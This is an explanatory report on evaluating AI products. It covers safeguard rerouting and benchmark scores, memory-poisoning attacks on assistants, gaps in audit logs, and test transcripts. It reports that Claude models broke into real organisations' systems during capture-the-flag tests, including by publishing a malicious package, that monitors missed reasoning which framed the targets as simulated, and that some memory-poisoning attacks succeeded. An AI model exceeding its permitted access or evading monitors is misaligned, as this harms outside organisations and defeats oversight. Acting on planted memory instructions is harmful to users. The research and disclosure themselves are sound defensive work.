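*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic explained the secrecy. According to the statement, people can probe a visible safeguard to learn what triggers it, so it takes time to make one robust enough, while an invisible safeguard can target fewer requests. Anthropic had therefore expected that keeping the safeguards invisible would let it release the model sooner and interfere with less legitimate work.

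The technical part of this argument is sound. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* cites boundary-point jailbreaking, a UK AISI method that gradually alters a prompt according to whether the classifier flags it. Without a flag, the method has much less information to guide its changes. But the post also asks why, if secrecy makes a safeguard stronger, Anthropic didn't use it against hacking and biological weapons, which seem more urgent. Anthropic doesn't explain this in its statement.

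The critics' strongest practical objection was that hidden mistakes go uncorrected, because users can't report false alarms they don't know about. User complaints about earlier filters that blocked harmless requests had helped Anthropic improve those filters. The safeguard could also have spread to more subjects without outsiders noticing. AI safety researchers couldn't tell whether their projects counted as frontier development, and some hesitated to use Fable 5 at all.

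Others objected to the restriction itself. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, who argued that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, which would advance the technology and concentrate power. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, wrote that the policy strengthened the case that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the researcher Nathan Lambert accepted Anthropic's right to reroute requests openly and asked why it hadn't handled AI research requests that way.

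In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz defended the aim but not the method. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic chose secrecy to disturb as few users as possible and achieved the opposite. A safeguard that affects 0.03% of requests does far more damage if many organisations suspect that it caused every strange answer they get. Openly downgrading ten times as many requests would be less disruptive, because the people affected would know and would still get Opus 4.8.

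That seems right for anyone who depends on the answers. An evaluator can work around a model that refuses a tenth of the questions, but can't do much with one that may have quietly weakened any of its answers on a subject. Mowshowitz also notes that every major developer's training suppresses some outputs in ways users can't see. Fable 5 differed in that its operator deliberately degraded help the model could otherwise have given, and chose which requests to degrade as they arrived.

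### The reversal and what each product showed

Anthropic reversed its decision within two days. It apologised and told Fortune and Wired, "We made the wrong tradeoff." It would now openly send requests about frontier development to Opus 4.8, as it did with requests about hacking and biology. Anthropic warned that this would produce more false alarms while it refined the classifiers. It revised the system card on June 11 and listed the change at the front.

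News reports sometimes confused the hidden safeguard with the visible ones. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reported that Fable 5 would "quietly reroute requests to a lesser model", but Anthropic had originally stated that the hidden safeguard would not switch models. The card describes how the safeguards that did switch models were disclosed differently in each type of product.

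| Where the user sends the request | What happens when a classifier flags it | How the user can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Web, desktop and mobile apps | The latest Opus model answers | A notice names the model |
| API, by default | The API blocks the request | The response gives a reason and a category |
| API, with automatic fallback turned on | A designated other model answers | The response records the switch |
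| Some other Claude interfaces | The latest Opus model answers | The software emits a "session event" |

This description comes from the revised card, but the list of changes includes none to how products reported a switch, so it probably applied at launch too. Anthropic therefore disclosed rerouting in every product, but not always on the screen. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, explains that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded a switch in a separate log event rather than in the answer. Anyone who saved only the answers would have credited Fable 5 with work by Opus 4.8.

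### How rerouting changed test scores

Independent evaluators had to decide whether to give Fable 5 credit for Opus 4.8's answers, count every refusal as a failure, or look only at tasks that Fable 5 had finished by itself. The first option is closer to what a customer gets.

The company Vals AI published scores calculated in the first two ways.

| Test | Counting Opus 4.8's answers | Counting refusals as failures |
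|---|---|---|
| Vals Index, its overall score | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions | 93.18% | 55.56% |

On the science questions, the choice moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th. The gap also shows that Opus 4.8 supplied correct answers to about 38% of the questions. The overall score hardly changed, so a reader who saw only that number could not tell how many of the science questions another model had answered. The overall score hides each part's contribution, as the 1% figure did for the two invented systems in the first section.

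Artificial Analysis, another testing company, included the fallback answers and ranked Fable 5 first on its index, with a score of 64.9. About 8% of the tasks had gone to Opus 4.8, most of them science questions.

Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, separates the work by model. It reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks, sometimes switching to Opus 4.8 partway through. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, and the pass rate on diverted tasks was 17.6%. The lower rate doesn't measure how much switching hurt performance, because the diverted tasks were different and may have been harder.

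Anthropic could make a cleaner comparison because it could also run Mythos 5, which outside evaluators could not get. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 84.3% and Opus 4.8 82.7%. Fable 5 fell back to Opus in 20.9% of its attempts. If those attempts had been typical ones, the expected score would have been

0.791 × 88.0 + 0.209 × 82.7 ≈ 86.9

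or about 2.6 points more than Fable 5 achieved. Perhaps the classifiers flagged unusually difficult tasks, or Opus 4.8 struggled to take over work that Fable 5 had started. The published averages can't distinguish these explanations, but records of the individual attempts might.

### Private test questions and the 30-day rule

Some evaluators never sent Fable 5 their best questions. Anthropic required all users, including business customers, to let it keep their prompts and answers for 30 days. It wanted the data to detect new attacks, especially those spread over many requests, and to reduce false alarms. It promised not to train models on the data, to log all employee access to it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

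Retention is a particular problem for people who write tests. A private question is useful only while developers haven't seen it, because a model trained on the answer can score well without being able to solve similar problems. Anthropic's promises reduce this risk, but evaluators can't check whether the company keeps them.

ARC Prize, a foundation that tests abstract reasoning, requires every company whose models it tests to agree to keep none of its data. It therefore declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5, but said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), published in July, reports verified scores for another Anthropic model. Anthropic had imposed the 30-day retention rule on Mythos-class models, a tier above Opus, so the rule was probably why ARC Prize did not test Fable 5.

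Anthropic kept data to protect the model, but doing so made the model harder to check. An exception for trusted evaluators would help, but it would also create a less monitored route into the system, so Anthropic would have to limit who could use it.

### The suspension and the July return

Users had little time to try the visible version. On June 12 the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationalities, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

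Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the model returned with a new classifier, which blocked more than 99% of attempts to use the technique Amazon had reported. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic sets its classifiers to catch many requests that are probably innocent, so that a narrow jailbreak is likely to unlock only low-risk help. This affects debugging because looking for mistakes in code can closely resemble looking for weaknesses to attack.

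How much these false alarms lower a score depends on what the test covers and how it handles rerouted requests, so two fair tests of the same product could give very different impressions.

Imagine a debugging benchmark that gives no credit for rerouted tasks, on which Fable 5 used to score 80. If a new classifier reroutes 70% of the tasks, and Fable 5 does as well as before on the others, its score falls to 24:

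0.30 × 80 = 24

On a website where people ask about anything and vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models, most prompts would not trigger a cybersecurity classifier. When one did, a voter might still like the answer from Opus 4.8. If Fable 5 won 60% of its votes, Opus 4.8 won 50%, and the classifiers rerouted 5% of prompts, the combined win rate would be 59.5%, only half a point lower than without rerouting. The numbers in both examples are invented, but they show how a change that ruins one kind of work can barely change a general average.

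Neither result would mean the underlying model had become worse. The benchmark would be more useful to someone who wants Fable 5 to debug software, while the votes would better suit someone who asks a broad mix of everyday questions.

### What the notices still leave out

App users now see a notice naming the model that answered, and the API returns the category of a refusal. An evaluator who keeps the full records can separate Fable 5's output from Opus 4.8's. This is a large improvement on a safeguard that mixed weakened answers with normal ones.

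But as Anthropic describes them, the notices don't include a classifier score, which the government testers had, or show which part of a request triggered the notice. An evaluator therefore can't estimate how a small change in the threshold would affect a benchmark result. Anthropic can also retune the classifiers at any time, and doing so makes earlier test results out of date, just as editing the system prompt does.

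A missing notice is weaker evidence than a notice. It shows that Anthropic's software did not report a switch, but it can't prove that nothing else altered the answer. Outsiders still have to take Anthropic's word that the hidden safeguard is gone.

Later models trigger the classifiers less often. Claude Opus 5, released in July, also passes flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, but less often than Fable 5 did, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, but more frequent interventions than Opus 5 has. Fable 5.1 is also allowed to search source code for vulnerabilities for any user. These improvements are specific to Fable 5.1, so an evaluator can't assume they apply to Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, without measuring the fallback rate again.

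## Memory and planted entries in AI assistants

Anthropic's hidden safeguard changed Claude Fable 5's answers while the model was writing them. An assistant with memory may also answer differently because of something from another conversation weeks earlier. Memory lets an assistant recall a user's allergies or job, but it also lets an outsider who plants a single false entry influence many later conversations. Security researchers call this attack *memory poisoning*.

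### Three kinds of memory

*Saved memories* are short notes, such as a user's preference for vegetarian recipes. The user can ask the assistant to save one, or the model can save one unprompted with a tool call. The scaffolding later puts the notes into the text the model reads.

*Chat history* lets an assistant use past conversations that nobody asked it to remember. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* describes this as a second kind of memory alongside saved notes. An investigation by the security researcher Johann Rehberger suggested that ChatGPT kept a detailed summary of old conversations and added it to the system prompt. Willison had first guessed that ChatGPT searched those conversations for relevant passages.

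*Memory files* are notes that an agent writes for itself and reads in later sessions. Claude Code keeps them as plain text on the user's computer, according to AI Productivity (2026).

| Kind of memory | What the user can inspect |
|---|---|
| Saved memories in ChatGPT | Each entry, in the settings |
| Chat history in ChatGPT | The old chats and, for some users, a summary of what ChatGPT remembers |
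| Claude Code's memory files | The full text |

According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT's memory summary may omit details that are less relevant or unsuitable. ChatGPT may also list sources below a personalised answer, but the list may not include everything that shaped the answer. Even when users can read everything stored, as in Claude Code, the file doesn't show which entries affected a particular answer.

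### Rehberger's report on ChatGPT in 2024

OpenAI introduced memory in ChatGPT in February 2024 and rolled it out widely that September, as The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024) reported. In May 2024, Rehberger told OpenAI that a website or document could use indirect prompt injection to plant false memories in ChatGPT. OpenAI closed the report as "a model safety issue, not a security concern", according to Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, Rehberger's own account.

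In June, Rehberger sent OpenAI a demonstration that combined a planted memory with an older flaw. ChatGPT's macOS app could leak private text through an automatically loaded image, as Copilot did in EchoLeak. OpenAI had known about the flaw since April 2023 and partly fixed it that December, but only in the web version. The planted memory triggered the leak in every new conversation, so the attacker kept receiving both the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies.

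OpenAI's September 2024 fix to the macOS app stopped the data from leaving, but Rehberger wrote that untrusted websites and documents could still plant memories.

The June demonstration showed that the memory flaw made the image flaw much worse. Similarly, a year later, hijacking ChatGPT Agent made its software flaws exploitable. OpenAI's first response would be understandable if a false memory only made ChatGPT give worse answers.

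ChatGPT's memory can now draw on past chats, uploaded files and connected accounts such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. Users also have more controls, including temporary chats that neither use nor update memory.

Attackers could still plant memories after the 2024 fix. Radware's researchers used ZombieAgent, a flaw that OpenAI fixed in December 2025, to plant lasting rules in ChatGPT's memory through a shared file. SecurityWeek reports that ChatGPT normally couldn't use memory in the same chat as connected accounts, but the planted rules bypassed this restriction.

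### Companies that planted recommendations

Rehberger and Radware demonstrated what an attacker could do. In a report published on February 10, Microsoft (2026) described ordinary businesses trying to alter assistants' memories for marketing.

Some websites have a button that offers to summarise the page with AI. The buttons that Microsoft's researchers examined opened the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in, like the links in Reprompt. The prompt contained a request for a summary, along with an instruction to remember the company behind the site as a trusted source or to favour it in future. The most aggressive prompts included complete advertising copy for the assistant to store in its memory.

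Microsoft's researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services. The report's introduction gives the figures as "over 50" prompts and 14 industries. All the companies were legitimate businesses, and one sold security products. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools that website owners could install, which their makers advertised as a way to get cited more often by AI.

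These figures count attempts. Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the entry, or how many later recommendations changed. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour people had reported earlier. The real number of companies could be much higher, since the count came from email and would miss buttons on web pages whose links nobody had emailed.

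Outsiders could have done some of this work, because the prompts are readable in the links. Checking whether the entries were saved in many accounts would require access to stored memories. Microsoft could presumably have checked this in Copilot, which it runs, but its report gives no figure for how many accounts saved them.

Microsoft compares planting these entries to adware, software that forces advertisements on people. A biased recommendation is harder to notice than adware's usual pop-ups because it looks like any other recommendation. In Microsoft's hypothetical example, a finance chief clicks a summary button and, weeks later, signs an expensive contract with the company that planted the entry. Microsoft also notes that many of the sites assistants are told to trust have comment sections, so an assistant might give extra weight to text that a stranger posted there.

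### Why one conversation is not enough

A tester who clicks one of these buttons gets a summary of the page, which may be good. The harm comes later, when the user asks for a recommendation in a different conversation. If the tester closes the account after the first answer, the test ends before the effect can appear.

Planted entries are no easier to find by starting from their effects. Suppose a planted entry makes an assistant keep recommending the same accounting software, and the user complains. A tester who asks the same question from a new account will probably get a more balanced answer, because the new account doesn't contain the entry. The tester may then wrongly conclude that the repeated recommendations were due to chance.

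In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured how much a single-session test can miss. They built sequences of tasks from AgentDojo, the test kit CAISI had used, and gave an agent a memory that lasted through each sequence. They placed a malicious instruction in something the agent read during the first task, then let it continue with ordinary work. They repeated this with five open-source memory systems.

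When the instruction was tuned to the memory system, the agent carried out the attacker's goal during the first task in 4% to 26% of runs, depending on the system, and during at least one later task in 30% to 71% of runs. Part of the difference is because a sequence had nearly eight later tasks on average, giving the attack more chances to succeed. But the success rate per later task was also higher than the first-task rate in all five systems. With untuned instructions, the rate per later task was lower than the first-task rate in all five, so a single-session test is most misleading about attackers who tune their instructions to the memory system.

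Testing with an empty memory can also exaggerate the danger. Yang and colleagues filled the memory with about 50 ordinary conversations before running longer sequences. The agent then carried out the attacker's goal in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and with one system it never did. Genuine entries compete with the planted one for a place in the text the model reads. Still, in 45% of sequences with the worst-affected system, the attack worked at least once.

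An account's chat history can affect test results. Willison once had to repeat an experiment because ChatGPT had inferred a location from earlier chats. Researchers often turn memory off to avoid this, as Wang and colleagues did when they compared chat interfaces with APIs. This makes the results easier to repeat, but the tests then miss any flaws in memory.

### An experiment with poisoned documents

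Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) followed planted entries from a document to a later conversation in *Hidden in Memory*. They paired 700 documents, such as news articles, emails and legal filings, with false facts about the user. In 500 cases, the false fact concerned the user's preferences, beliefs or character. In the other 200, it was meant to change what an agent would do, such as where it sent files. The researchers added text to each document designed to make the assistant save the false fact, then asked the assistant an ordinary question about the document.

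An entry affects a later conversation only if the assistant stores it, retrieves it and acts on it:

share affected = share stored × share retrieved × share acted on

Pulipaka and colleagues tested the later stages separately so they could still compare models that rarely stored an entry with the others. The table shows results for assistants whose model decided what to save. The last column gives results on tasks related to the planted entry when that entry was in the text the model read.

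| Model | Stored false preferences or beliefs | Stored entries aimed at an agent's actions | Acted on those action entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much better at refusing to store the action entries than at ignoring them later. Its retrieval rate was 94%, so the formula gives

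0.065 × 0.94 × 0.60 ≈ 0.037

or about 4%. This is a rough estimate because the rates come from different samples. When Pulipaka and colleagues linked the stages for each model, the attack succeeded in 3% to 66% of related agent tasks. It succeeded in no more than 5% of unrelated ones, so a tester who asks random questions after planting an entry would usually see nothing wrong.

The attacker in the experiment had realistic access to the assistant. They controlled one document and couldn't see the stored memories, the system prompt or the later conversation. The attack did require the user to give the document to the assistant. The researchers also spent about 200 rounds refining the attack on another model, which takes effort but no special access.

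The study is weaker in its use of imitation assistants, which Pulipaka and colleagues built partly from leaked or reconstructed system prompts. Language models also judged most of the results. The researchers therefore tried 25 attacks on each of four real websites, and planted the entry 24 times in ChatGPT, 24 in Claude, 22 in Kimi and 16 in Gemini. These attacks had already worked in the laboratory, so the counts show that the laboratory results carry over to real products, but they don't measure how often a new attack would succeed. Gemini sometimes reported that it had saved a memory when none was visible in the settings.

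The set-up around a model strongly affected how often it stored the false entry. In a smaller set of cases, GPT-5.5 stored the entry 97% of the time in the researchers' imitation of ChatGPT's set-up, but only 3% of the time in their imitation of Claude's and 1% in Gemini's. These set-ups differed in the system prompt, the memory tool and the way they presented documents to the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored the entry 36% of the time in Claude's set-up and 77% in ChatGPT's.

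Some other experiments assume unusual access. In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) note that earlier attackers could write directly into memory. Their attacker only typed questions, yet planted entries 98.2% of the time and misled the agent in 76.8% of attacks. But all users of the agent shared one memory, so one user's questions could affect another's answers. Dong and colleagues cite a ChatGPT setting called "Improve the model for everyone" as a real example of such sharing. OpenAI describes the setting as permission to use people's chats and memories to improve its models, which is different from users sharing one memory.

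In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on a medical records agent. The attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini when the agent's memory was empty, but less than 7% of the time when the memory already held six genuine entries, two of them about the targeted patient. They used only one pair of patients, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere, but Yang and colleagues found the same tendency in a much larger test.

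### Defences and their costs

Microsoft advises people to review their assistant's memories, delete any they don't recognise and occasionally clear the rest. This is sensible, but it depends on people visiting a settings page, and a planted preference for a brand can look just like a real one. Clearing everything also removes the useful entries.

Deleting a single bad entry may not be enough. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the memory systems often copied the malicious instruction into new entries as the agent worked, and deleting only the original would have left these copies in place. The copies were involved in 37% to 63% of the cases in which a tuned instruction resurfaced, depending on the system.

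An assistant could also record where each entry came from and give less weight to those from outside sources. This works only if the record survives every rewrite, which is hard when software merges a user's remark and a sentence from a web page into one summary. A rule against saving anything from outside documents would lose useful details, such as the dates in a booking email. It also might not stop the marketing prompts Microsoft found, because they arrive in the box where the user normally types.

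Asking the user to confirm each entry would cover both routes, but it would interrupt them often, and people who see many harmless requests may start approving them without reading. Confirmation also fits poorly with systems where separate software decides what to store after the conversation. Pulipaka and colleagues didn't test confirmation, user review or records of origin, so their results don't show how much protection these would give.

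The researchers tested instructions telling the model not to save memories from outside documents. A simple version barely helped GPT-5.4, which still stored 96.8% of the false preferences and beliefs. A more carefully optimised version cut this to zero and Kimi K2.6's rate to 6.2%. But when the researchers adapted the attack to the defence, Kimi's rate rose to 64.6%. The instructions didn't stop models from saving things when users asked directly, so their main drawback is the false sense of security they give.

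Sunil and colleagues filtered stored entries by a trustworthiness score and found that a strict threshold could reject all of them, while a loose one missed subtle attacks. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) describes a similar tradeoff in memory design, where saving and retrieving more information helps agents with long tasks but gives attackers more opportunities.

Developers can also reduce the authority of stored text. Cisco researchers found a way to poison Claude Code's memory that affected every project and survived a restart. Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, written by a member of the Cisco team, calls this the right fix for the high-trust route the team had found. The change doesn't prevent false entries from being stored, and it probably also gives genuine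 preferences less weight.

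## Logging failures and what only the holder of the records can find

An investigator can't tell whether a planted memory changed an assistant's recommendation without a record of which memories the model read. Investigators also need records of the emails Copilot retrieved and the web requests ChatGPT Agent made. Operators keep many of these records and share some with business customers, but the records can have gaps, and sometimes nobody reads them for months.

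### What a log holds and who reads it

Microsoft gives its business customers an audit log for Copilot, and almost none of the information in it can be seen from Copilot's replies. Each entry records the user, time, application and model version. It should also list every file or email Copilot opened, with its sensitivity label, and show whether Copilot read or changed it. Other fields record whether a policy blocked access, whether Microsoft's filters detected a jailbreak attempt in the prompt, and which document, if any, contained hidden instructions.

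The entries contain only ID numbers for the prompts and answers, which Microsoft stores elsewhere. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* explains that this is sensible because, if the text were in the general log, every administrator could read employees' private questions, and so could an attacker who took over one administrator's account.

Security staff use logs to trace intrusions, and compliance officers use them to check who opened regulated data. The operator's teams search them for faults and misuse, and lawyers may demand them in court. A log detailed enough for all these readers is also worth stealing. But an intruder or a dishonest employee may want to keep their own actions out of it.

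### Files that Copilot read without recording them

On July 4, 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio was testing a product that relied on Copilot's audit log when he noticed that entries for file summaries sometimes didn't name the file, though they should have. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, written by Korman, explains that this could happen by chance, but a user could also cause it deliberately with a simple request.

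The flaw let people open files without leaving the usual trace, though only files they were already allowed to read. An employee about to join a competitor could have collected documents this way, and a hospital could have lost track of who had seen a patient's records.

Korman reported the flaw immediately. Microsoft began trying to reproduce it on July 7, and by July 10 Copilot's behaviour had changed, though Microsoft hadn't announced a repair. On August 2, Microsoft told Korman that a full fix would come on August 17. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes an independent test after that date, in which the log listed the files correctly.

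Microsoft rated the flaw "important", one level below "critical", and gave it no CVE number, so it did not enter the public catalogue that lists EchoLeak. Microsoft first told Korman that it issued CVE numbers only when customers had to act. That contradicted *Toward greater transparency* (2024), in which Microsoft promised numbers for critical flaws in cloud services even if customers had nothing to install. When Korman pointed this out, Microsoft replied that the flaw wasn't critical.

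Korman accepts that this follows Microsoft's policy but disagrees with the policy. The catalogue's rules, which Microsoft quoted when it announced the policy, also recommend disclosure when a flaw requires a risk assessment by someone other than the supplier. Korman has the better argument, because a company that had searched its log and concluded that nobody opened a certain file would need to reconsider, and couldn't do so without knowing about the flaw. On August 14 Microsoft told Korman that it had no plans to inform customers, so they had to learn of the flaw from Korman's article and the press.

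The logging failure may date back to at least August 2024, when Bargury said that attackers could use Copilot to take data without producing logs, as Dark Reading's *How to Weaponize Microsoft Copilot for Cyberattackers* reported from the Black Hat conference. Korman and heise online's *AI assistant* both regard the two as the same problem. If they are right, Microsoft left it unrepaired for about a year after a public warning.

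A tester who read only Copilot's replies would have seen an accurate summary and no sign of the flaw. Finding it required the audit log, which any customer's administrator could open. Korman needed only to compare a known action with the log entry it produced, without seeing Copilot's code or model.

Datadog's *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) used the same method on Microsoft's tool for building custom agents. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, changed the settings of a test agent, waited a day and compared the log with Microsoft's list of events it should contain. Four kinds of change left no entry, including removing an agent's login requirement and turning off the record of its conversations. Someone with editing rights could therefore have exposed an agent to strangers without leaving evidence of either the change or what the strangers asked.

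Microsoft rated this flaw "important" too and had fixed it by early October 2025. In November Datadog found that two of the four events were again missing at least some of the time. In March 2026 Microsoft replied that its engineers couldn't reproduce the problem.

Occasional gaps are much harder to find than constant ones. If a log loses each entry with probability *p*, the chance that *n* test actions will reveal at least one gap is

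1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A tester would need 59 actions to catch, with 95% confidence, a log that loses 5% of its entries at random, and about 3,000 to catch one that loses 0.1%. The tester would also have to vary the wording of requests to expose a gap like the one Korman found, which depended on how the user phrased the request.

### The open database at DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, attracted worldwide attention in January 2025 with R1, a reasoning model that rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a lower cost. Researchers at the cloud-security company Wiz checked DeepSeek's security by surveying about 30 of its public web addresses, and within minutes they found a database that anyone on the internet could open. Fortune (2025) reported that it required no password.

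The database held more than a million log entries, dating from January 6. They contained users' chats in plain text, details of DeepSeek's internal systems, and secret keys, which programs use to prove their identity to other services. Wiz told DeepSeek, which promptly secured the database. Wiz published its findings at the end of January.

Visitors could run any command on DeepSeek's database. Wiz only checked what the database contained, but warned that, depending on the settings, an attacker might also have taken passwords and other files from the server. An intruder could probably have changed or deleted entries too, so the logs might be poor evidence of whether anyone got in before Wiz, and Wiz doesn't say whether anyone did.

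Chatting with DeepSeek's assistant would not have revealed the leak, because the assistant worked normally. Outsiders found it quickly and without special access, using ordinary techniques for surveying a company's servers that a red team specialising in prompts might never try. Wiz argues that the immediate dangers of AI products come from the infrastructure around the models. Wiz sells protection for such infrastructure, but this case supports its argument, since nobody had to trick a model to get the data.

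Attackers also target outside evaluators' systems. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys in March 2026 and used up a substantial amount of its credit for running public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive in either incident. Giving more outsiders copies of a developer's logs would give attackers more places to try.

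### The test transcripts Anthropic read months later

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

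The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access. In fact, a mistake in the set-up had left the test machines online, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside company that built the environments, had noticed. The six runs made up three incidents:

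- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. It then used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's systems.
- An internal research model broke into a company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

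These were private tests rather than conversations with customers, so an outside tester had no replies to examine. The evidence was in the transcripts, which recorded what the model wrote, the commands it ran and their output. The two victim organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions. The public registry that carried the malicious package removed it automatically after about an hour, but an outsider who examined the package would have had no obvious way to trace it to a test at Anthropic.

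Irregular probably held some of the evidence too, since Anthropic writes that both companies could have checked transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. No independent researcher had these records, so the public learned of the incidents only because Anthropic looked and published what it found.

Anthropic could have looked much earlier, since it initially dated the first incident to April, about three months before the review. A letter to Anthropic on the website of US Rep. Casar's office points out that the search followed OpenAI's disclosure and expresses doubt that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic's account gives little reason to disagree, because the company had the transcripts all along but didn't discover the open connection until the review.

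The first search also missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access, because the AI agents it relied on to find relevant transcripts overlooked them. Anthropic discovered the omission in August while gathering records for METR, which it has engaged to investigate. The missed transcripts included a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into real systems in January.

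Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million, or about 2%, that showed signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is reassuring, but Claude was reviewing the work of other Claude models, and such a review can fail. Anthropic's tests showed that one of its new automated monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning repeatedly described the surroundings as a simulation.

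Anthropic's staff had been too ready to accept the same reasoning. In July they called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude seemed to believe that its targets were simulated. By September they had rerun the models from various points in the transcripts with altered evidence and studied their activations. Clearer evidence that the targets were real barely changed what Mythos 5 did, unless that evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the models' behaviour as biased reasoning and recklessness. An outsider with only the transcripts could have questioned the July explanation, but would have needed access to the models to test it this way.

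UK AISI caught a comparable problem much faster. OpenAI (2026) describes a hacking test that UK AISI started on July 25 with internet access deliberately enabled. Models from OpenAI and another developer went beyond the simulated network they were supposed to attack. On July 28, UK AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and its staff contained the activity within about an hour. They later counted 19 events, two of them involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitoring network traffic during a test evidently helps, though here it took three days to raise an alarm.

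Anthropic found another gap in a system that ordinary users never see, where 133 million contractor chats had run without its bioweapon filters. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic searched the stored chats and flagged 1,197 as high-risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or red teaming. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. A contractor might have noticed that harmful answers were getting through, but someone testing the public product would have found the filters working. The discovery led Anthropic to consider other such gaps more likely.

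### How long to keep records

If Anthropic had deleted its test transcripts after 30 days, the July search would have reached back only to late June and missed the incidents from January and April. Test transcripts contain little private information about customers, so a developer can keep them for years with little risk to privacy. Keeping customers' conversations that long is harder to justify because they contain more private information.

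Anthropic introduced its 30-day rule for Fable 5 partly to catch attacks spread over many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of someone who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt until one gets past the safeguards. Each attempt may look unremarkable on its own. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that stolen customer accounts are hard to spot without comparing activity over time.

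Records also help a company look for victims after it learns of a flaw. Microsoft finished repairing EchoLeak about four months after Aim Labs first made the attack work, so a search for earlier thefts would have needed at least that many months of records. Keeping records for 30 days helps a company catch attacks in progress but is often not long enough for this kind of investigation.

The first argument against retention is that stored conversations can be stolen. If people use a product at a steady rate, a year of conversations gives a thief about 12 times as much as a month's. But a short limit offers only partial protection. The entries in DeepSeek's open database went back little more than three weeks, so a 30-day limit wouldn't have removed any of them.

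Courts can also override a company's promise to delete data. OpenAI normally erases deleted ChatGPT conversations within 30 days, but in May 2025 a judge in the copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers ordered it to preserve them. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), the judge wanted to know whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence of copyright infringement. The order also covered private conversations that people had deleted for unrelated reasons.

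The duty to keep new conversations ended on September 26, 2025, but OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) states that the company still holds some data from April to September of that year. Only a small legal and security team can open it. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also warned that keeping data longer increases the risk of a breach. The company had a reason to emphasise this risk because it was resisting the newspapers' demands, but the risk is real. The order did not affect business customers with *zero data retention*, because OpenAI never stores their prompts or answers.

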